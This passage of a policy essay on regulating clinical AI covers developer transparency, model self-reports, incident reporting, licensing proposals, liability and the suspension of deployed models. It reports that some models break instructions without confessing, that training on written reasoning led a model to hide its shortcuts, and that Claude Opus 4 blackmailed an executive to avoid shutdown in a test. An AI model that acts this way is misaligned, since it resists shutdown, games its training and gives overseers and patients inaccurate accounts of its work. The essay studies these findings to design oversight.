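A developer can publish a lot and still leave out evidence that matters. METR reviewed the internal version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which contained examples missing from the public one. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The withheld examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring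 was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing. It did redact material in November, when METR assessed how far AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other AI developers. METR was free to state its overall conclusions and to disclose that there were redactions. One conclusion, in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but that they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

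ASRS publishes what happened but hides the reporter's name. In METR's November assessment, the public knows the company's name but cannot see most of the key evidence. Other developers cannot learn from a failure they never hear about, though Anthropic may well have good commercial reasons for withholding the evidence, and some details could help attackers. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on judgements outsiders cannot inspect, and that companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly check. Incident reports would be easier to compare if every developer had to describe the same things: the model version, its instructions, its tools, what it did and how anyone noticed.

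### The model as its own reporter

A model produces the outputs that fail, so it could in principle report its own failures. OpenAI's researchers tested this in December 2025 by training a version of GPT-5 to follow each answer with what they called a confession. In it, the model lists the instructions it was supposed to follow, assesses whether it followed them, and reports any shortcuts or uncertainties. A grader rewards the confession only for honesty, and the confession does not affect the reward for the main answer.

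In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model disobeyed its instructions and did not report it in an average of 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, so the proportion of violations that went unreported depends on how often the model misbehaved. It would be one in ten if the model misbehaved in 44% of cases, but nearly half if it misbehaved in only 10%.

OpenAI found that models mostly failed to confess because they had not recognised that they had done anything wrong. A confession might therefore reveal that a model guessed at the contents of a scanned document it could not open, but it would not reveal that the model had misread "metformin held" as a short pause. False confessions also take up doctors' time. If a model writes 10,000 letters a day and wrongly confesses in 1% of them, doctors have 100 more letters to check every day.

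*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google penalised shortcuts and mistakenly applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning, which punished candour. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who looked only at the first figure would have thought the training was working. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

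This looks a lot like what happened to doctors' reflections after the Bawa-Garba case. Doctors and models both disclosed less once disclosure could count against them. The remedies are similar too. OpenAI rewards a model's confession separately from its answer, much as aviation has NASA collect incident reports while the FAA enforces the rules.

The causes are different, though. Doctors became more guarded because they expected punishment, and even a rumour that their defence organisations denied made them expect it. A model's output can change without any such expectation, because each training step adjusts the model's parameters towards text that scored well. If reasoning that mentions a shortcut scores badly, the model will write less of it. A hospital can try to reassure its doctors, but to undo the change in a model, the developer has to correct the scoring and train the model again,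 or go back to an earlier version.

Training pressure can also affect confessions indirectly. Suppose a developer keeps confessions out of the reward but uses them to decide which behaviour to train away. Training will gradually remove the misbehaviour that the model confesses and leave the rest. After several rounds, the model may confess to very little because the misbehaviour that remains is the kind it does not confess. The FAA would have a similar problem if it used ASRS reports to decide whom to investigate. A developer can guard against this by searching some transcripts for shortcuts without looking at the confessions, and then checking how many of those shortcuts the model admitted. Sari and colleagues used the same approach to compare patients' notes with staff reports.

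Just culture also includes sanctions for recklessness, which have no clear equivalent for a model. The developer still has to stop the model from taking shortcuts, and can often do so by changing whatever rewarded them, such as a test that the model could pass without doing the work. Hospitals do something similar when, after a root cause analysis, they buy ampoules that are easier to tell apart instead of telling nurses to be more careful.

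### One fault in every copy

An incident report about a model applies to every copy that runs the same version with the same setup, so it applies more widely than a report about a clinician. Colleagues may learn from a surgeon's report of a mistake, but it gives little evidence of how often they make the same one.

However, the reports have to reach one place. Suppose 200 hospitals each use the same model version for 500 letters a day, and a fault in the version spoils one letter in 10,000, or 10 letters a day in total. Suppose also that staff report 5% of the bad letters, the share of harmful admissions that staff reported in the study by Sari and colleagues. Each hospital will then see one report about every 400 days and will probably treat it as a one-off. A national recipient will get about 15 a month, all describing the same fault.

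If the first report comes with the log, the developer can replay the case, find out how often the error recurs and look for its cause. That one report, rather than 15, may then be enough to justify a correction for all 200 hospitals, or for only one if the fault lies in that hospital's instructions. A recipient modelled on ASRS should therefore remove the names of the patient and the reporter but keep the model version, the instructions and the retrieved documents.

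Until the developer has a tested fix, hospitals can have people write the affected letters, or stop using the model if the fault is serious enough.

The fix doesn't correct letters the model has already written. If the version has been in use for 90 days, about 900 patients have a faulty letter. Hospitals have to search their logs for these patients and contact the patients' GPs, as they would recall the patients of a surgeon whose work had proved unsafe.

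Other developers also need to hear about the fault, because their models may well have the same one. A developer that fixes its own model and tells only its own customers would be doing what the airline did in 1974.

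## Licensing, sanctions and who answers for a model

Charts, reviews and incident reports can show that a practitioner is dangerous, but someone then needs the power to act. With doctors, that power comes mostly from the licence, which a regulator can restrict, suspend or withdraw. Courts can also award damages to injured patients. People who propose licensing clinical AI hope for similar control over software.

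### What sanctions are for

Sanctions on doctors have five purposes: to deter carelessness, remove dangerous practitioners, correct those who can improve, compensate patients and maintain public trust.

Sanctions cannot deter a model, because it has nothing to lose, and threatening it may backfire. *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a study by Anthropic, placed models in fictional companies. In one version of the test, Claude Opus 4 discovered that an executive planned to shut it down and tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave few other options, but the result suggests that a threat of removal would not reliably make a model more careful.

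The company behind a model can be deterred if it expects to pay for the harm it causes. Most negligent harm never leads to a claim, however. Localio, Lawthers and colleagues (1991), in *Relation between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence*, estimated that fewer than 2% of negligent injuries in New York hospitals did so. If a company pays for only a share q of the harm it causes, each payment would have to equal

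harm / q

for the company to bear the full cost on average. At 2%, that is 50 times the harm. Courts normally award far less, so patients bear most of the cost. Even with doctors, the evidence for deterrence is thin. Mello, Frakes and colleagues (2020), in *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*, reviewed 37 studies, most of which found no link between a greater risk of being sued and better care.

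Removing doctors from practice can work well because a few of them attract many of the malpractice claims. Studdert, Bismark and colleagues (2016), in *Prevalence and Characteristics of Physicians Prone to Malpractice Claims*, found that about 1% of US physicians accounted for 32% of paid claims over ten years. Some of those doctors work in specialties where patients sue more often, but a regulator can still look for the worst few and leave the rest alone. Copies of one model version all have the same parameters, so a regulator can't single out the worst few in the same way.

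Correction often works better on a model than on a doctor, but a regulator's order to improve a model is an order to its developer or deployer.

When a doctor in an NHS hospital is negligent, a state-backed scheme pays the patient on the hospital's behalf, so compensation does not depend on punishing the doctor. The same arrangement could cover a model's errors.

Maintaining public trust is the hardest purpose of a sanction to achieve by acting on a model. A tribunal suspended Dr Bawa-Garba for a year after judging that she was unlikely to endanger patients again. The GMC argued that public confidence required striking her off. People disagreed about whether she deserved to lose her career, but the hearings at least concerned a person who could explain what she had done. A bereaved family would get little from hearing that a hospital had deactivated a model version.

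UK law also allows the family to sue only people and organisations. The Law Commission of England and Wales explains in *AI and the Law* (2025) that AI systems cannot be liable because they have no legal personality. Courts in other countries have reached similar results. In 2024 Air Canada suggested to a Canadian tribunal that its website chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay the passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed.

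Legislators could change this, since companies are legal persons and have no feelings either. But a company has assets and directors, whereas an AI system with legal personality would have only the money its owner gave it, and the owner could use the system to avoid claims.

### Three licensing proposals

In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) propose licensing AI much as states license nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who work under varying degrees of supervision. They see limits in device regulation because the FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools mostly for narrow tasks, whereas a generative model can work across many. According to Penn LDI, they also worry that nobody will be clearly accountable if one company builds a generative product's foundation, a second fine-tunes it and a third adds plug-ins.

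Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published a second proposal in JAMA in April 2026. It covers autonomous clinical AI, which IOMC's *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026) describes as agents that make care decisions without a clinician reviewing each case.

The third is *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), the Cicero Institute's model bill for state legislatures. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, founded the institute. Legislators introduced earlier versions of the bill in Idaho and Iowa in 2026, and neither passed.

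| | Bressman and colleagues | Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel | Cicero Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what holds the licence | An AI system, for listed functions and patient groups | An AI system, for a defined scope in one setting | The company that runs the service |
| Entry | Tests of each competence, then a supervised "residency" | Exam scores at or above the human median, then supervised deployment | Insurance, a bond and background checks, then a provisional licence, normally for two years |
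| Who decides | Ideally a new federal board; otherwise the FDA before release and state boards afterwards | A new federal Office of Clinical AI Oversight | A state licensing director |
| Continuing checks | Updated tests every year, plus clinical results | Renewal every one or two years, plus monitoring | Annual performance reports |
| Main sanctions | Probation, compulsory patches, suspension, revocation | Loss of the licence | Fines, restrictions, suspension, revocation |
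| Who answers for harm | Clinician and institution at first, developer as autonomy grows | The deploying institution has a large share | The company, with limits on some damages |

Bressman and colleagues hold the clinician and the institution liable while a clinician supervises the AI or the task is high-risk. They shift liability to the developer when the AI works with more autonomy on lower-risk tasks. This is reasonable if the supervision is real, but it gives the developer a reason to keep its product officially supervised. A company could sell a tool that almost no clinician has time to check and leave the liability with those who sign off on its output.

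Bergman and his co-authors argue mainly from the shortage of doctors. In an interview with Penn LDI, Bergman says AI that only helps existing clinicians cannot close a gap of tens of thousands of physicians. His example is a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its doctors. Before seeing patients under supervision, the AI would have to reach the human median on all three steps of the US medical licensing exam and on any relevant specialty exam. It might then take histories and recommend next steps, but it could not prescribe without a clinician.

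The exam is probably the weakest part of this scheme. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (Nori, King and colleagues, 2023) reported that GPT-4 beat the exam's pass mark by more than 20 points. Current models are much stronger, and an exam that every leading model passes cannot help a regulator choose between them. The regulator would have to rely mostly on the supervised period, whose value depends on how many cases it covers and who reviews them, as in Utah's pilots.

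The Cicero bill would give the regulator's director 30 days to say whether an application is complete and another 90 to decide on it, or 120 if it needs a full ethics review. If the director misses the deadline, the company would automatically get a provisional licence once its representative swears that it meets the minimum requirements. That licence would last 90 days or until the director decides. The deadline would prevent officials from blocking applicants by doing nothing, but it would also let an understaffed office approve a medical service without assessing it.

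Tightening the rules later would be difficult. A new rule that materially restricts AI providers needs six votes from a nine-member advisory board and evidence of a risk to patients. The governor appoints the members and can dismiss them at any time. The bill also lets the AI treat certain patients despite limits on location or numbers, if a physician refers them or attests that they qualify. These patients include people with several chronic conditions and people who cannot get a timely appointment with a human. Some of the patients with the most complicated needs could therefore be among the first to use a service the state meant to keep small.

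The Cicero Institute replies that people already use consumer chatbots for medical advice with no oversight, and that a licensed company would at least have to carry insurance. As an example, the bill suggests cover of $1 million per incident and $3 million in total. If one fault seriously injured 90 patients, the $3 million would come to about $33,000 each. But the bill tells the director to take the number of patients into account, so a state could require much more. The bill also caps damages for pain and other non-economic harm while a company is on its provisional licence and substantially complies with the rules, except in cases such as gross negligence.

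Investigators might also struggle to find out what went wrong. The company must keep a copy of every version of its algorithm for two years so that officials can replay a patient's case, but the bill exempts components the company cannot access and gives general-purpose language models as an example. In many products, the language model would be the component that made the decision.

### Objections to licensing AI

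Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye responded to the proposal by Bressman and colleagues in an accompanying JAMA Internal Medicine editorial, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*. They are more sympathetic than hostile, calling the idea a clever thought experiment and agreeing that licensing would be more flexible than current regulation. But they think existing rules can deal with many single-purpose tools, and that some central body would still have to assess each model's potential for harm before anyone used it. They call liability for AI errors "a thorny question" and doubt that medical boards' experience with people would give a new board the expertise to judge AI.

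The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US physicians, objects to the word "licence" itself. The AMA says its delegates adopted policies at a June 2026 meeting under which AI should be an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker. An AMA resolution on AI's scope of practice, written for the same meeting, cites the Cicero bill. In August, *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) reported on a framework in which the AMA insisted that doctors remain central to care.

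In November the AMA went further with a policy that separates AI as a tool from the practice of medicine. It headlined one piece *Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI* and used the phrase "don't call it doctor" in a press release.

This does not rule out every kind of official permission. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) quotes a footnote from the AMA's October framework, which defines licensure as "authorization for an AI system to operate in a defined clinical capacity". The AMA adds in the same footnote that this is not a licence to practise medicine. Bressman and colleagues also want to license defined functions, so on this point they are closer to the AMA than the headlines suggest. The Cicero bill is further from both because it creates a new kind of healthcare provider with its own patients.

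The clinical worries of the AMA's members deserve an answer, even though the members have an obvious interest in keeping AI from replacing them and, under the Cicero bill, regulation must not protect the incomes of existing professions. Yam News (2026), a Taiwanese news site, reports one example from the June debate. An AI mistook a patient's haemoglobin level for HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar. A normal haemoglobin of 13 grams per decilitre would look like an HbA1c of 13%, a sign of badly uncontrolled diabetes. A physician who saw the laboratory report would probably notice the error.

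Some doctors also fear that health systems will give AI to poor communities and physicians to everyone else. Whether AI would help patients at Bergman's rural clinic depends on what care they would otherwise have. For someone who would wait weeks for an appointment, a moderately good AI may be an improvement. But if the clinic stops trying to recruit a doctor because it has the AI, the same patient may be worse off.

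Another objection is that the United States already has a regulator for medical software. The FDA can demand evidence before a product goes on sale, collect reports of harm and require recalls. It also deals with a manufacturer that has money and a legal address. The AMA has called for the FDA to oversee generative AI according to risk. Keeping AI under device law would also spare developers from dealing with 50 state boards.

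Device law works less well when a product has no fixed purpose, because the FDA judges a device against its intended use. The law also exempts some software whose advice a clinician can check independently, although clinicians may not check it. FDA approval can also limit the damages patients recover. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court barred many state-law claims over devices that had passed the agency's most demanding review. Most AI tools reached the market by easier routes, to which that ruling generally does not apply.

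The Cicero bill classifies AI as a service rather than a device in an attempt to avoid FDA regulation. But a state's classification cannot change federal law, and under its own terms the bill does not authorise anything that federal device law expressly prohibits. A company could therefore hold a valid state licence and still face FDA action.

The European Union has dealt with compensation separately from permission. Its new product liability directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. An injured patient has to show that the software was defective and caused the injury, but not that anyone was negligent.

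### Accrediting the organisation

A regulator could accredit the hospital that runs a model instead of licensing the model itself. *Regulation of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Jackson, Sendak and colleagues, 2025) suggests copying the rules for US clinical laboratories, which come from the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA) of 1988.

Under CLIA, a laboratory needs a federal certificate for the kind of testing it does, and stricter rules apply to more complex tests.

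1. The laboratory names a qualified director, who remains responsible even after delegating tasks to others.
2. Before using a new test on patients, staff verify that it performs as the manufacturer claims in their own laboratory.
3. Several times a year, an outside body sends samples whose contents it knows. Staff must test them in the same way as patients' samples and must not send them elsewhere for a second opinion.
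4. Inspectors visit about every two years.
5. A laboratory that repeatedly fails on one substance may have to stop testing for it, while its other work continues.

If AI were overseen this way, the hospital would be the accredited body. It would keep its accreditation when the model was updated, provided it verified the new version before using it. Nobody would have to decide whether an updated model is still the same practitioner. An outside body could also send every accredited hospital the same invented patient records and compare the letters their models wrote.

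The comparison with laboratory analysers is weaker because language models are harder to check and to replace. A blood sample has a known potassium level, but doctors may disagree about what belongs in a discharge letter. A laboratory can usually buy another company's analyser if one proves faulty, while a hospital that has built its systems around one language model may take months to replace it. Small hospitals might also be unable to afford the staff to oversee a model.

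Under CLIA, federal officials can impose serious penalties on individuals. In 2016, they revoked the certificate of a California laboratory run by Theranos, a blood-testing company that had misled patients and investors about its technology, and barred its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, from owning or running a laboratory for two years. By then, Theranos had been selling tests to the public since 2013. Accreditation gave officials the power to act, but they still needed information about where to look, and a former employee's complaint helped prompt the inspection that exposed the laboratory.

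### Clinicians in the "moral crumple zone"

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how the nearest human can take the blame when an automated system fails, even if they had little control over what happened. This protects the system and the company that built it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

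In March 2018, one of Uber's experimental self-driving cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. US accident investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off when Uber's software was driving, and had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged the car's operator, Rafaela Vasquez, who had been looking at her phone. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

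Vasquez was careless, so some of the blame was hers. But the company had given her the job of watching a machine that almost always worked, which people do badly.

A doctor who signs a model's letters has a similar job. Suppose she signs 30 letters a day for 200 days a year, 2% of the drafts contain a serious error, and she catches 70% of the errors. Of the 120 faulty drafts, she will sign 36 without noticing the error. Any of those 36 could lead to a complaint against her, even if she is as careful as any of her colleagues.

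The liability scheme that Bressman and colleagues propose could make this worse, because it leaves the clinician and institution responsible for the riskier functions. The AMA published a liability framework in October 2026. As Nonalgorithmic describes it, responsibility depends on each party's authority, access to information and ability to prevent harm. Under the framework, developers answer for design, health systems for where and how they use the AI, and physicians for the judgement they can meaningfully exercise.

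When a letter tells a GP to restart metformin because a new version of the model misread "held", the doctor who signed it bears some responsibility, because she had the patient's notes and could have corrected it. The hospital decided how many letters she had to sign in an hour. A court might reasonably expect her to find the mistake if she had ten minutes for the letter, but if she had 40 seconds, the fault lies mainly with the hospital. The developer changed the version and was in the best position to warn about it.

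Freeing clinicians from all responsibility would give them less reason to read the letter. It would make more sense to hold them to what a competent colleague could do in the same time, and to hold the hospital responsible for how much time they are given.

According to Nonalgorithmic, the Cicero bill has the opposite problem because it binds a company by licence but shields the one physician involved. Under the bill, a company whose AI orders treatment must name a medical director to oversee safety, but the title does not by itself make that physician liable for the AI's decisions. A patient could presumably still sue the director for the director's own negligence, but nobody with a medical licence automatically answers for a particular decision.

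### Suspending every copy at once

A regulator that suspends a model version removes every copy in its jurisdiction on the same day, whereas colleagues take over a suspended doctor's few hundred patients.

Driverless cars have shown how this can work. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody had been hurt. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that after the ban the company paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, although California has no authority over other states.

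The ban did not affect city streets, where Waymo's cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week. California had suspended only freeway driving, just as regulators can stop a surgeon from performing one operation and allow the rest. The difference is that freeway rides also stopped in Texas and Arizona, without any car there having to make an error first.

A suspension can also cause harm if people switch to something less safe. Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than with comparable human drivers. If that held on freeways, moving passengers into ordinary cars would lead to more injuries. But most of those miles were probably on city streets, so the figure is little help in judging whether California was right.

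The same trade-off applies to discharge letters. Suppose a model writes 10,000 a day and normally makes a serious error in 0.5% of them. A new fault affects the 3% of patients who take a particular drug, and 10% of their letters are now dangerous. If the hospitals switch the model off, hurried doctors write the letters and make serious errors in 1.5% of them.

| Response | Letters with a serious error each day |
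|---|---|
| Keep using the model for everyone | about 79 |
| Switch it off for everyone | 150 |
| Switch it off only for patients on that drug | about 53 |

Switching off the whole model would nearly double the number of errors, while suspending it only for the patients affected by the fault would cut errors by a third. But the hospitals need to know which patients those are, and on the first day they may know only that something is wrong. If the possible harm is severe, it may then be right to stop the model completely until they find the cause, even though ordinary errors would increase.

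The effect of suspending a model also depends on how well doctors can still work without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% afterwards. Other changes at the centres may explain part of the drop. But if doctors do lose skills, each year of reliance on a model makes it harder for a regulator to suspend it, because doctors become less able to do the work themselves.

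Regulators could deal with some of this in advance by making a tested fallback a condition of permission. A hospital might have to run one ward without the model for a day every few months. The Cicero bill requires a continuity plan in case a company fails or loses its licence, and the company must transfer patients' data to a named custodian within 72 hours. It has much less detail on who would treat those patients in the meantime.

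A suspension also needs a condition for ending it. A suspended doctor may return after retraining, but a model's developer has to show that it has fixed the fault, which can take time. Waymo had issued two safety recalls by the end of November, and Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports that one still had no fix.

### A named officer at the hospital

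At Bristol, nobody had a duty to act on bad results. British medicine later gave part of that duty to the responsible officer. By law, this officer must respond to concerns about colleagues, and the employer must provide enough money and staff for the job. The GMC makes the final decision, so the employer cannot settle the matter alone.

A hospital could name a similar officer for its deployed models, with four duties.

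1. Keep a list of every model in use, with its version, instructions, tools and data sources.
2. Receive the audits, surveillance alarms and incident reports about each one.
3. Decide at set times, and after every significant change, whether the hospital should go on using it.
4. Stop a model or restrict its use when patients may be at risk, and tell the regulator.

England already has part of this in an NHS safety standard, DCB0160, which requires organisations that introduce health software to appoint a clinical safety officer. The officer must be a registered clinician and oversees the assessment of the software's risks. The Cicero bill has two such posts. The company's designated responsible official receives legal notices and certifies its reports, and the medical director oversees clinical safety. The bill does not expressly give either the power to switch the service off, and one person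 may hold both posts.

The power to stop a model matters more than the officer's title. An officer who has to ask the finance director first may lose a day, and the model can write another 10,000 letters in that time. The officer also needs protection from the employer. There is a precedent in EU data protection law, which bars a company from dismissing or penalising its data protection officer for doing the job.

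Without such powers, the officer would become another crumple zone, publicly blamed for a model they could not control. Even with them, it would be unfair to judge the officer by whether a patient came to harm, since some faults will escape any check. A regulator could instead ask whether the officer knew which version was running, read the reports and acted on alarms within a reasonable time. An officer who ignored alarms could lose their professional registration, so the sanction would fall on someone it can deter.

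The officer still could not repair the model or see other hospitals' incidents, so the developer would also need a named person, with a duty to tell every hospital's officer about faults and planned changes. That duty would probably have to come from the law rather than from contracts, because a small hospital has little bargaining power against a large AI company.
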